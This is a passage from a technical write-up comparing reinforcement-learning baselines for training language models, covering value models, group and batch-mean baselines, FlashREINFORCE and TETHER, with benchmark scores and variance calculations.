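| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 71.5% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | – | 29.8% |

The middle column seems to be SAO without its improvements to value-model training. If so, replacing groups with an ordinary value model added 1.4 points on average across the four maths benchmarks, and the improved training added another 2.7. SAO's lead appeared only after about 400 steps. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that PPO would lead on long tasks with batches of 128, so the lead may not persist with much larger batches.

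Wei and colleagues list VAPO, which used batches of 512, among the methods with strong results relative to GRPO. Other researchers have had mixed results with it. Hou and colleagues ran it in their asynchronous system, where it reached 91.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for plain GRPO, but it collapsed after about 90 steps. It also scored below plain PPO on two of the three tasks in the EasyPPO experiments.

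Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO using the same total number of responses for both, with 16 responses per prompt for Dr. GRPO. BPCO did better on the larger maths dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about the same with another. On open-ended prompts graded by rubrics, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the number of responses doesn't account for the value model's computation and memory.

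### Single responses without a value model

The comparisons above change two things at once, because the value model also allows training on single responses. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, keep the single responses and drop the value model. Their baseline is the mean reward of the whole batch, so every prompt gets the same one:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j.$$

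One experiment compared a batch-mean baseline with a group-mean baseline, using the same loss, data and delay between generating responses and training on them. The batch-mean run used 128 prompts with one response each, and the group-mean run used 32 prompts with four responses each. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the batch mean was ahead by 0.43 points on average, but over the last seven, the group mean was ahead by 0.22. Each run's score typically changed by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so the two methods were effectively equal.

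The choice of problems helps to explain why a baseline that ignores the prompt does so well. The actor initially solved each problem between 20% and 80% of the time. If the success rates are spread evenly over that range, the mean square of the advantage is 0.25 with the batch mean, 0.29 with a leave-one-out mean over groups of four, and 0.22 with a perfect value for each prompt. The leave-one-out figure is the highest because three other responses give a poor estimate of the success rate. But if the actor solved half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the batch mean would be much the noisiest of the three, at 0.25 compared with 0.12 for the leave-one-out mean and 0.09 for the perfect value.

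FlashREINFORCE also depends on how the loss combines responses of different lengths. Suppose half the responses succeed in 1,000 tokens and half fail after 3,000. The successes have an advantage of +0.5 and the failures −0.5, but if every token counts equally, the failures get three times as much weight. Hu and colleagues therefore average the loss over the tokens in each response, so each response counts equally. When they switched a run to equal weight per token, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

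The method also discards a whole response if the actor's token probabilities have changed too much, on average, since the response was generated. Training collapsed by step 1,237 when single tokens were excluded by the same measure, but remained stable when whole responses were excluded. Over 6,000 updates with the full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average AIME accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.7%.

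These results weaken one argument for value models, because training on single responses doesn't strictly require one, but they don't settle whether a value model would do better. Hu and colleagues didn't train one for comparison, and they accept that it could improve credit assignment across the turns of a long task. Hou and colleagues tested a simpler baseline for single responses, the mean of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. The actor trained with it scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its 80.4% before reinforcement learning. But those rewards came from older versions of the actor, and the run lacked FlashREINFORCE's other components, so the batch mean might have done better.

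### TETHER: mixing the two baselines

A developer who already samples groups can use both kinds of baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues' method, TETHER, mixes the leave-one-out mean $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ with the value model's prediction:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t}).$$

The coefficient $\rho$ starts at 0, so the value model has no influence until it has begun to learn. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have minimized the squared error in predicting the observed rewards, then moves the current $\rho$ 5% of the way towards it.

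Mixing the two baselines helps most when they make different errors. For a problem with a success rate of 0.5 and groups of four, the leave-one-out mean has a standard error of 0.29. If the value model's errors are the same size and unrelated to those of the mean, an equal mixture has a standard error of 0.20.

The program must compute a batch's advantages with the coefficient $\rho$ fitted on earlier batches. Fitting $\rho$ on the current batch first would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is subtracted from, which would break the independence condition and bias the update.

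Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems. It earned more reward than an ordinary value model on all four. Compared with the group mean, it did better on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, about the same on CodeIO, and worse on Sudoku.

On Sudoku, $\rho$ rose highest even though the ordinary value model performed worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the value model eventually became accurate, but that relying on it too early had already slowed the actor's learning. Starting from the group mean avoided much of this slowdown.

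An alternative, EVPO, uses only the value model when its explained variance on a batch is above zero, and only the group mean otherwise. But an explained variance above zero only shows that the value model beats a constant. In the example where the actor solves half its problems 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, a leave-one-out mean over four responses already has an explained variance of 0.52. EVPO would still use a value model that scored 0.1, although the group mean is far better. Venkatraman and colleagues note that EVPO may still be preferable when batches are too small to fit $\rho$ reliably, or when the value model changes too fast for a running average.

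TETHER needs both a value model and several responses per prompt. It suits a developer who wants better credit assignment from an existing GRPO system, but training still has to wait for slow responses in each group.
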